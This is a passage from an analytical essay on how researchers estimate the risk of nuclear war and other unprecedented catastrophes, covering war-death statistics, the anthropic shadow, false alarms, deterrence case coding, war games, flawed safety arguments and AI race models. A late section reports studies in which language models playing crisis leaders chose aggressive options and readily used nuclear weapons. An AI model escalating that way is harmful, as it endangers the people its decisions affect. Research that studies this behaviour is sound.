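Other researchers did find a change in the same data. Earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, but *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the sizes of all the wars and used the data to estimate when the pattern was most likely to have changed. The best estimate was 1950. Hjort said in Apollon that the date was uncertain and that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after it was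 clear.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, worried that researchers who already believed in a turning point would go looking for it. So they used a method that allowed any number of changes at any dates, and first tested it on artificial data where they knew the answer. In the historical record, they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. This supports the idea of a long peace, but also suggests that the years of the two world wars were unusually violent and that part of the later peace was a return to more normal levels of violence.

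The results also depend on the choice of measure. Fagan and colleagues describe work by Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, who compared wars before and after the middle of the century. They rejected the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war but not for others. Some researchers divide battle deaths by the world's population to estimate an average person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that this measure will nearly always show a decline, even if wars are as large and frequent as ever.

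Even if the break around 1950 is real, nuclear weapons may not have caused it. The United Nations, NATO and the political settlement in western Europe all date from the same few years, so supporters of each explanation can point to the same drop in battle deaths.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

If nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Every historian who studies it will therefore find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. This is an observer selection effect, because we can observe only histories in which we exist. So far we have ignored this effect and treated the clean record as something that could have turned out differently.

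Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it makes us underestimate the risk of catastrophes. They are mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and the eruption of supervolcanoes. Suppose an eruption has a probability P of 0.5 in some long period, and humanity has a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving one. Among 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, only 50 still have people on them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the share is

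PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Inhabitants who took this share as the risk would put it at about 9 per cent. The true risk is 50 per cent, 5.5 times their estimate. The error grows as Q falls, and if nobody can survive an eruption, no inhabited planet will have had one. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record when an event would certainly kill everyone.

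Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. Our inability to have had different evidence does not matter by itself. For example, Sarah fishes using a net with six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally she would learn almost nothing about small fish. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one in either case.

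To apply this to catastrophes, Thomas imagines a Martian who has been watching the earth from a safe distance. She could have seen it destroyed, so its survival is evidence for her that the risk is low. An earthling who talks to her can have all the same evidence about the earth's history. He knows only one thing she doesn't, that he is the earthling, and this is not further evidence about the risk, so he should reach the same estimate.

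We can see why the 5.5-fold error disappears by comparing two hypotheses, that the risk of an eruption in each period is 1/2 and that it is 1/11. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 0.1, and the record contains one eruption in 11 periods. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as probable if the risk is 1/11. Given that we survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if the risk is 1/2, because people on dangerous planets who survive have usually had few eruptions. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11, the frequency in the record. One head in 11 coin tosses would give exactly the same odds in favour of a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance. In Thomas's view, those who warn of an anthropic shadow have concentrated on how survival affects the record, which raises the estimated risk, and neglected the evidence from survival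 itself, which lowers it.

Thomas expects some philosophers to resist this. The number of people who ever live depends on whether a catastrophe happens, and philosophers disagree about how that should affect the beliefs of someone who does not yet know which person they are. Thomas thinks we should be able to reason about ordinary coins without first answering such a strange question. If he is right, the 81 years favour a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by two to one, even if any nuclear war would have killed everyone.

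Most nuclear wars would probably leave people to record them. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* classes nuclear war as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Its journal version adds that some nuclear wars would be much smaller, such as one limited to a few high-altitude explosions meant to damage electronics. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a war, and the chance of war were 0.5, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would give an underestimate of only about 6 per cent. The underestimate could be somewhat larger for people who write about deterrence, since a war might spare most of humanity but destroy the cities where they work.

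### Whether a single event has a probability

All of this assumes that nuclear war has a probability. Some statisticians define probability as the frequency of an event in a long series of similar trials, and a war that would happen at most once has no such series. Others define it as a reasonable degree of belief, which can apply to a single event. The harder practical question is whether anyone can justify a particular number.

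The engineer Alon Orlitsky doubted it in his talk at the 2022 workshop. As the National Academies reported, he argued that nuclear war either happens or does not, and that predicting it is impossible. He contrasted it with problems that involve many possible events, each of them rare. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a formula for such problems while working on the German Enigma code during the Second World War. The formula uses the number of kinds seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 300 of the first 1,000 words of a play appear only once, the chance that the next word will be new is about 300/1,000, or 30 per cent.

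Orlitsky and his students used the formula to predict how many terrorist attacks would occur in different types of city, including cities that had had few or none the year before. Their data covered more than 50,000 attacks in about 12,000 cities, and the predictions were close to the actual numbers. The formula can't give a useful estimate for nuclear war, because all 81 years on record are of one kind, years without nuclear war. No kind of year has occurred exactly once, so the formula would put the chance of a new kind at zero.

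Orlitsky is right about the formula, but nuclear war is hard to predict because people disagree about which other events, if any, are similar enough to use, not because the outcome is binary. Whether it will rain tomorrow is also a yes-or-no question, and forecasters answer it well because they have thousands of similar days to learn from.

He also argued that the problem must be unsolvable because two eminent researchers could not agree on whether nuclear war had a probability. He was referring to *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), in which Hellman debated Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols. But Cerf did not deny that there was a probability. He thought that people could see the risk was unacceptable without a number, and that someone could twist the numbers to support any conclusion.

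Hellman thinks that numbers make disagreements easier to settle. James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, said that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, another former defence secretary, said that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons would destroy nations. Hellman argues that we cannot tell which of them was right until someone states how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable.

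He admits that nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, but thinks we can find upper and lower limits. A risk of 1 per cent a day is far too high, because war would be almost certain within a year. A risk of one in a million a year is far too low, because deterrence would last about a million years. He narrows the range to between 0.1 and 10 per cent a year, and takes 1 per cent as the right order of magnitude. At that rate, someone born today who lived for 80 years would have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war.

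*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out how a nuclear war might start but does not calculate its probability. In their 2023 report, the National Academies accept that analysts have to make assumptions, and ask them to state these clearly and explain how they affect the results.

The record supports Hellman's upper limit but not his lower one. About 60 years of deterrence without a nuclear attack would have been very unlikely at a risk of 10 per cent a year. The record cannot rule out risks below 0.1 per cent a year, because lower risks fit it even better. For the lower limit, Hellman instead argues that at 0.1 per cent a year we should expect about 1,000 years of peace, which would include about ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and 100 lesser ones. He doubts that deterrence could survive them all, but whether it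 could depends on how close each crisis would bring us to war.

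## Tests on near misses, crises and war games

No crisis has yet ended in nuclear war, so Hellman had to guess how dangerous another crisis like the Cuban one would be. Researchers have records of false alarms, weapon accidents and conventional crises, and they can put people through simulated crises. Some of these events are precursors, lesser events that could lead to nuclear war. If a theory about nuclear war also implies something about these events, researchers can test it without waiting for a war. They then have to argue that what holds for these events would also hold for nuclear war.

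### Two theories of accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he used these incidents to compare two theories about organisations that run dangerous technology.

High reliability theorists studied how organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control have so few accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists some of the answers. These organisations have several independent channels for communicating and making decisions, let the people closest to a danger act quickly, train constantly, and learn from their mistakes. Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it, argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody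 foresaw and in which one failure quickly causes another.

Neither theory implies that there should have been a nuclear war by now, so we can't use the long peace to decide between them. But they differ on many points that historians can check.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | Catch errors | Add complexity and cause new errors |
| After a false alarm | People find the cause and correct it | People avoid blame, and trouble returns in another form |
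| In a severe crisis | Few serious safety failures | Several, in combinations nobody expected |

Sagan thought nuclear weapons were an especially hard test for normal accident theory. The commanders had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to prevent an accident, so serious failures even there would be strong evidence for the theory.

One of his examples is a missile launch during the Cuban crisis. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes his account. When the crisis began, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test that the base had already scheduled. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left this one as it was. The base launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October 1962, under approval given in advance and without further orders from Washington.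 The country's leaders were watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know about the launch. Fortunately, the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite to detect it. Apparently nobody with the power to stop the test considered how it might look from Moscow.

Two days later, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, warned NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, of an attack. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, they reported that a nuclear weapon would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9.02 a.m. A tape simulating an attack had been running when a real satellite appeared on their instruments. Officers waited for news of an explosion, but none came. The false warning came from a radar that the military had turned towards Cuba during the crisis to make the country safer by giving extra warning. Other radars that could have checked the report were not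 working.

Sagan found the same problem in a 1968 bomber crash. The Air Force kept a B-52 near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. One of these bombers crashed nearby with four nuclear bombs on board. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the crash scattered plutonium and that the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. If a bomb had gone off, the explosion could have been mistaken for the kind of attack the crew was there to report.

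Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this record better. Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, two of the researchers he had grouped under high reliability theory, objected that they had only studied how some organisations operated so safely and had never claimed that any organisation could rule out accidents. If they were right, Sagan had attributed to them a stronger theory than they held. His evidence about backup systems would still count against the view that adding more backups always makes a system safer.

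### One alarm, two readings

None of these incidents led to war. Sagan treats them as evidence of danger, but someone else could treat them as evidence that the safeguards work. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* says that no false alarm in the past 50 years led to a loss, mostly because engineers had designed the systems very conservatively.

The best-known false alarm shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America because a technician had put a training tape into a computer that was in use. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the crews who controlled America's Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning and that at least ten fighters took off. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without him.

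According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellites had failed to confirm the attack after six minutes, and leaders decided not to retaliate, which sounds like a safeguard working. But the episode sounds like a safeguard failing in the National Security Archive's summary of declassified documents, which says that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way.

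The military then moved its training exercises to a separate site, as high reliability theory would predict. Seven months later, in line with normal accident theory, a faulty computer chip caused new false warnings. According to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, an official report on the alert of 3 June 1980 emphasised that officers needed only a few minutes to find out that there was no attack. The report also noted that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that he considered the situation very serious. Yet National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that he also expected "human safeguards" to prevent another false alert from causing a crisis.

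Anyone who would call every false alarm that ends without war a success, or every one a lucky escape, is fitting the alarm to a view they already hold. The alarms also provide little evidence about the last safeguard, which matters most. Suppose a false alarm has to get past three safeguards to cause a missile launch, and the third has stopped all five alarms that got past the first two. If the third safeguard fails independently with probability f each time, the chance that it stops all five is (1 − f)<sup>5</sup>, which is still 5 per cent when f is 0.45. It could therefore have a failure rate anywhere from near zero to almost half.

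Insurers can learn more from near misses than people who study nuclear war can, because insurers also see accidents. Nobody can calculate how many false alarms there are for every nuclear war. At the National Academies workshop, Gesmann said that devices in cars now record near misses, which insurers otherwise never hear about. If a group of drivers has 50,000 emergency stops and 100 crashes in a year, the insurer knows that there are about 500 stops for every crash and can use this ratio to judge a driver who has never crashed.

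Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, reads Sagan's study as showing that accidents are likely to cause a nuclear war at some point. If false alarms continue forever and each has the same small chance of starting a war, one eventually will. But Sagan's cases do not show whether that is likely to take 50 years or 50,000. They are better evidence about how organisations make and correct mistakes, because the archives contain many examples of both.

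### How many deterrence crises survive recoding

Unlike false alarms, some conventional crises ended in war. Researchers can therefore compare threats that worked with threats that failed, if they can agree on how to classify them. Several researchers argued about this in the journal *World Politics* in 1989 and 1990.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, criticised historians who had concluded from detailed studies of crises that leaders do not respond to threats as deterrence theory implies. The historians had mostly chosen crises in which deterrence had already failed. In a hypothetical group of 200 states tempted to attack a neighbour, half face a threat of retaliation. If 10 of the threatened states attack and 40 of the others do, threats have prevented three-quarters of the attacks that the threatened states would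 otherwise have made. But a historian who studies only the attacks will find 10 leaders who ignored a threat and will miss all those who were deterred.

Studying too many cases causes the opposite error. Achen and Snidal give the example of a study that compares pairs of states that share a superpower ally with pairs that don't, and finds that the alliance lowers the chance of war by 10 per cent. If half the pairs never had any reason to fight, the effect on the others must be twice as large.

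Achen and Snidal also wrote a rational account of what President Kennedy might have been thinking in a crisis. They wrote it to show how flimsy such accounts are without other support, whether the author is attacking deterrence theory or defending it. They did not offer it as evidence for the theory.

Even a single crisis can be hard to classify. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the government on Taiwan. The United States sent forces to the area, and China did not invade. Achen and Snidal point out that one study counts this as a success for deterrence, another counts it as a failure, and a third leaves it out because the crisis was not acute enough. Deterrence succeeded if the United States was trying to prevent an invasion, but failed if it was trying to prevent any attack.

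The argument over whether Huth and Russett's crises included 34 successes or at most two was about the same kind of decision. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, accepted ten cases after going back to the histories, coding the cases themselves and having students code them independently. Fearon reports that they examined 67 cases from two versions of the data, discarded 53 and set a few more aside for lack of evidence.

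Even the two possible successes among the ten are doubtful. In 1964 the United States persuaded Turkey not to invade Cyprus, but according to Huth and Russett, who were studying military threats, it did so by threatening to cut off economic aid. In May 1967 Egypt deterred Israel from attacking Syria, but only briefly. If we apply both teams' objections, none of the ten cases counts as a success.

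Both teams agreed on what deterrence means but disagreed about how to tell whether a challenger had intended to attack. Huth and Russett looked for visible signs, such as troop movements and public threats. Lebow and Stein thought governments move troops for many reasons, so they wanted documents and other historical evidence of a serious plan. For example, they found that the Soviet Union had put only diplomatic pressure on Turkey in 1946. Huth and Russett replied that British intelligence had reported threatening Soviet troop movements that March.

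Either rule can distort the results. Suppose 20 challengers seriously intend to attack, and threats stop 12 of them. All eight that attack leave war plans in the archives, but only three of the 12 that back down had made any. A researcher who counts only cases with war plans will find 11 cases and three successes, a success rate of 27 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent. Suppose another ten challengers move troops but are only bluffing. A researcher who counts every troop movement will find 30 cases and 22 successes, or 73 per cent.

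In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) defended their approach as one that anyone could check and repeat. They argued that researchers need rules for judging intentions that do not depend on how a crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had none. This is their best point, because a historian who knows that a challenger backed down may conclude that it never meant to attack, and so not count the case as a success of deterrence.

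Their own rules still required judgement. They count a use of force as a failure only if it causes more than about 200 deaths, so they count Syria's intervention in Jordan in 1970 as a success for Israeli deterrence. They also revised their list of cases. In the 1984 version, they included Britain's attempt to deter Italy from invading Ethiopia in 1935, but they later decided that the British navy had only been taking precautions. Since Italy did invade, dropping this case removed a failure. Their statistical model classified 78 per cent of the outcomes correctly in 1984 and 84 per cent after the revisions. They gave reasons for each change, but they already knew how every crisis had ended, so the improvement is not an out-of-sample result.

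Later researchers have not settled the matter. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* introduced new cases from 1895 to 1985 and counted compromise as a third possible outcome, which helps classify crises in which a defender threatens war but also makes its ally give something up. *Practicing Coercion* reanalysed both teams' data and concluded that Lebow and Stein's cases supported deterrence theory more strongly than Huth and Russett's did. Lebow does not believe any reformulation will make the theory fit the cases better.

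If the researchers did agree, they would have tested whether leaders take threats seriously when a conventional war is possible. To apply the result to nuclear war, we would have to assume that leaders weigh threats the same way when they could lose their whole country, and deterrence theorists disagree about that.

### Making past events worse

Risk analysts usually treat the historical record as fixed, although chance played a large part in it. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Gordon Woo suggests another way to use near misses, by asking what small change could have turned a past event into a disaster and how likely that change was.

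A downward counterfactual is a version of the past with a worse outcome. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* describes how a group of analysts can look for one. They start with a real event, and someone suggests a change that would have made the losses perhaps 10 per cent larger. The next person suggests something worse, and they continue round the table until nobody can think of another plausible change. People seldom do this unprompted. Psychologists have found that when people imagine how the past might have been different, they imagine it going better about nine times out of ten.

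The earthquake that struck Nepal in April 2015 killed about 9,000 people. It happened just before noon on a Saturday, when schools were closed and many villagers were outdoors. It wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, many of them built of mud and mortar. If school had been in session and one person had died in each wrecked classroom, the schools alone would have added about 26,000 deaths. Woo puts the chance that such an earthquake would strike during lessons at about 20 per cent. This matches a school week of six six-hour days, which takes up 36 of the week's 168 hours, or 21 per cent.

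This works because the timing of an earthquake does not depend on school hours. The method is much less precise when the outcome depended on a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were using depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to Arms Control Wonk, three officers on board voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov voted against. We do not know how many Soviet officers in his place would have voted to fire.

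We would also have to guess what would have happened next. Suppose the chance of a vote to fire was 1 in 3, the chance that the torpedo would then explode among the ships was 1 in 2, and the chance that this would lead to a general nuclear war was also 1 in 2. The chance of nuclear war by this route was then 1 in 12. Historians could also defend 1 in 20 for the first figure and 1 in 10 for the last, which would lower the chance to 1 in 400.

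Woo's other examples include the 2004 tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. In 1833 a similar earthquake off Sumatra had sent most of its tsunami into the open ocean. Woo argues that analysts could have foreseen the 2004 disaster by imagining the 1833 earthquake 1,000 km to the northwest. Perhaps they could, but he chose the earthquake and the direction after 2004. Analysts in 1999 could have imagined thousands of other disasters, most of which still have not happened. A better test would be to have analysts publish a list now and see whether later disasters appear on it more often than on lists made in other ways.

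Downward counterfactuals are therefore most useful for finding events that a risk model has left out. They can show that a model of nuclear war is incomplete if, for instance, it omits the possibility of a submarine losing contact with Moscow, but not that the model correctly explains the events it does include.

### Experiments with players

War games let researchers change one condition and run a crisis again, which historians cannot do. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer did this with 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams played the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to a cyberattack, some had a way to attack the rival's system, and others had both conditions or neither.

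The researchers compared three hypotheses. Leaders who are unsure whether their weapons will work might strike first, before they lose them, or they might become more cautious. The third possibility was that leaders who believe they can disable the enemy's weapons might become more willing to attack them. The players who feared for their own systems showed no immediate inclination to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers found more danger in players who could attack the rival's system, because they tended to plan more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to let subordinates or machines make launch decisions.

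This result counts against a popular argument that vulnerable weapons lead to a first strike. The researchers had no nuclear war to fit their three hypotheses to, and the hypotheses implied different behaviour. But nobody dies in a game, so players may take risks that a real leader would not. The comparison between teams can still be valid even if the amount of aggression is unrealistic. If the attack rate is 20 per cent among teams with a cyberweapon and 10 per cent among teams without one, the real rates might be 2 and 1 per cent, and the cyberweapon would still double the risk. But if real leaders distrust an untested cyberweapon far more than players do, the difference could disappear.

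Older games are also useful, because real officials played some of them. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War games played by American policymakers and officers. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none. If they held back only because they feared nuclear retaliation, they should have been much more willing to use the weapons against those opponents. Some may still have feared retaliation by a nuclear-armed ally, so the games do not rule out deterrence. But they are evidence that the long peace has other causes too.

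Researchers have begun to replace human players with language models, which can play thousands of games cheaply. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive. Those choices hardly changed when the researchers told the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. These models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

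In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They readily used nuclear weapons, and none chose to give in or withdraw. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he argued that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what we know about human reasoning. The officials Pauly studied were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so a theory of human restraint may hold for people even if it fails in Payne's games.

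### Setting the rules before the result

Researchers could improve most of these tests by settling more of the details before they look at the evidence. For example, someone comparing the two theories of accidents could choose a date when the military added a second warning system. High reliability theorists would have to predict that fewer false alarms reached senior commanders after that date, and normal accident theorists would have to predict that as many or more did. Both groups would have to agree on who counts as a senior commander before anyone opened the files.

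Historians could test deterrence in a similar way. They could give coders the documents from each crisis up to the day before it ended, with the names removed, and ask whether the challenger intended to attack. Coders who did not know the outcome could not treat a challenger's retreat as evidence that it had been bluffing. Most would recognise Munich and know how it ended, but they probably would not recognise the 1906 dispute over the border between Egypt and Turkish territory. If the coders disagreed about half the cases, that would also be worth knowing, since no statistical analysis of those cases could be more reliable than the coding.

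These precautions don't help if every theory predicts the same result. Believers in deterrence and believers in luck both expect most false alarms to end harmlessly, so another harmless alarm is not a severe test of either view. The finding that vulnerable teams hand over launch decisions is more useful, because historians can look for the same behaviour in real governments. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in case an attack cut them off from Washington. This example could be a coincidence, but researchers could list the other governments that had most reason to fear such an attack before checking whether they did the same.

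## How much weight a model of an unprecedented catastrophe deserves

Governments have to decide on dangerous technologies long before researchers can finish such tests. Sometimes a government has little to go on except a calculation about an event that has never happened. Nobody can check the result against past catastrophes, but a minister who reads it still has to decide how far to act on it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

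Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Its authors may have relied on a false theory or made a mistake in their arithmetic, and no argument can fully allow for its own failure. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

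P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

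The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Medical journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000, but according to one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction rates also leave out the many flawed papers that are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues identify three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be adequate but the model built from it may leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had omitted the reactions of one form of lithium. The calculation may also be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars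 spacecraft in 1999 by mixing imperial and metric units. If the theory, model and calculation have chances of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98 of being right, the chance that the whole argument is sound is the product, about 0.92.

The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example, the thousandfold increase depends on setting it at one in a thousand. If we set it at one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. It is a free parameter, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually the hardest term to estimate. They point out that almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher, in reply to the objection that errors could also mean the true risk is lower. This is a good reason to raise the estimate, but we still don't know by how much.

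### Could a particle collider destroy the earth?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could turn the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. One team used the rate of those collisions and the number of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

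Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival might be luck, since people can live only on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the omission of this point from an important safety report as proof that the report was flawed. The example is weaker than they suggest, since the corrected risk was lower than the original one. And if Thomas is right that our survival is evidence about the risk even though we could not have observed anything else, the omission may not have been a flaw.

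By 2008 the worry had moved to black holes that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might produce. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they were stable and neutral, the fast-growing kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But all three rely on modern physics, so a single misunderstanding could affect more than one.

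Ord and colleagues asked what would make the collider experiment acceptable. If we tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of destroying the earth must be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that nobody had justified a figure that low and that the safety report should not be the final word. A physicist could answer that nobody had justified a higher figure either. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

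### A race to build AI

People who model catastrophe from AI have even less to work with than the physicists, who had a well-tested theory. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) say that theoretical models are necessary because data about competition between AI developers are lacking. Green and Shapiro complained about models that nobody tested even though data were plentiful, whereas these modellers acknowledge that they have almost nothing to test against.

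*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

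Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth almost s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival will therefore accept second place if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. This is as safe as the leader can afford to be. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe.

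Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and give a formula for the average risk when every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely. As long as μ is no greater than e, the risk for n teams is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Surprisingly, if the teams choose their precautions without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, the n + 1 in this formula becomes n.

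| Number of teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

If two teams know nothing about their capabilities and both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cuts its safety to 0.4 wins about 60 per cent of the time, but its expected payoff falls to about 0.24, so it has no reason to cut. Once the teams know their capabilities, a leader with a narrow lead of 0.1 has to cut its safety to 0.1. Wider leads allow more safety but are less common.

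### Which assumptions produce the danger

This result is non-trivial in the sense used earlier, because the model does not assume that knowledge is dangerous. But it depends on how capability is distributed. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have a capability of 0 or 1, and e is still 1. If they know both capabilities, a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe, while two equal teams undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. The teams are equal half the time, so the average risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know nothing, each does best to vary its safety level at random, so that the other cannot undercut it by a small amount, and the average risk is again 50 per cent. Knowledge makes no difference to the risk under this distribution, and nobody knows whether this distribution or the original one is closer to that of real AI developers.

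The danger itself depends on more basic assumptions. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which leaves out safety work that also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also assumes that teams choose only once and cannot make agreements or inspect one another. Most importantly, it assumes that a winner who neglects safety will probably cause a disaster. The model can help explain why developers might neglect safety, but it is not evidence that powerful AI is dangerous.

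A policymaker might still learn from the direction of the model's results. *Racing to the precipice* notes that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. Bova and colleagues use this to study a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner would give away half, and the teams regard those donations as only a fifth as bad as a disaster. The promise reduces effective enmity from 1 to about 0.56 and the risk with two teams from 67 to 45 per cent. Nobody should believe either percentage, but sharing the prize reduces the temptation to cut corners in many similar models. The benefit disappears if the winner breaks its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts.

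Han and colleagues change several of the assumptions. In their model, the race takes many rounds, and developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize can be won soon, it matters far more than the income or the cost of precautions in each round.

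Two careful developers share the prize, and so do two careless ones, but the careless pair finish s times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

This does not mean that they will be careful, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be either, a careful developer wins a quarter of the prize on average. A careless one wins three quarters, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Caution spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

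p > 1 − 1/(3s).

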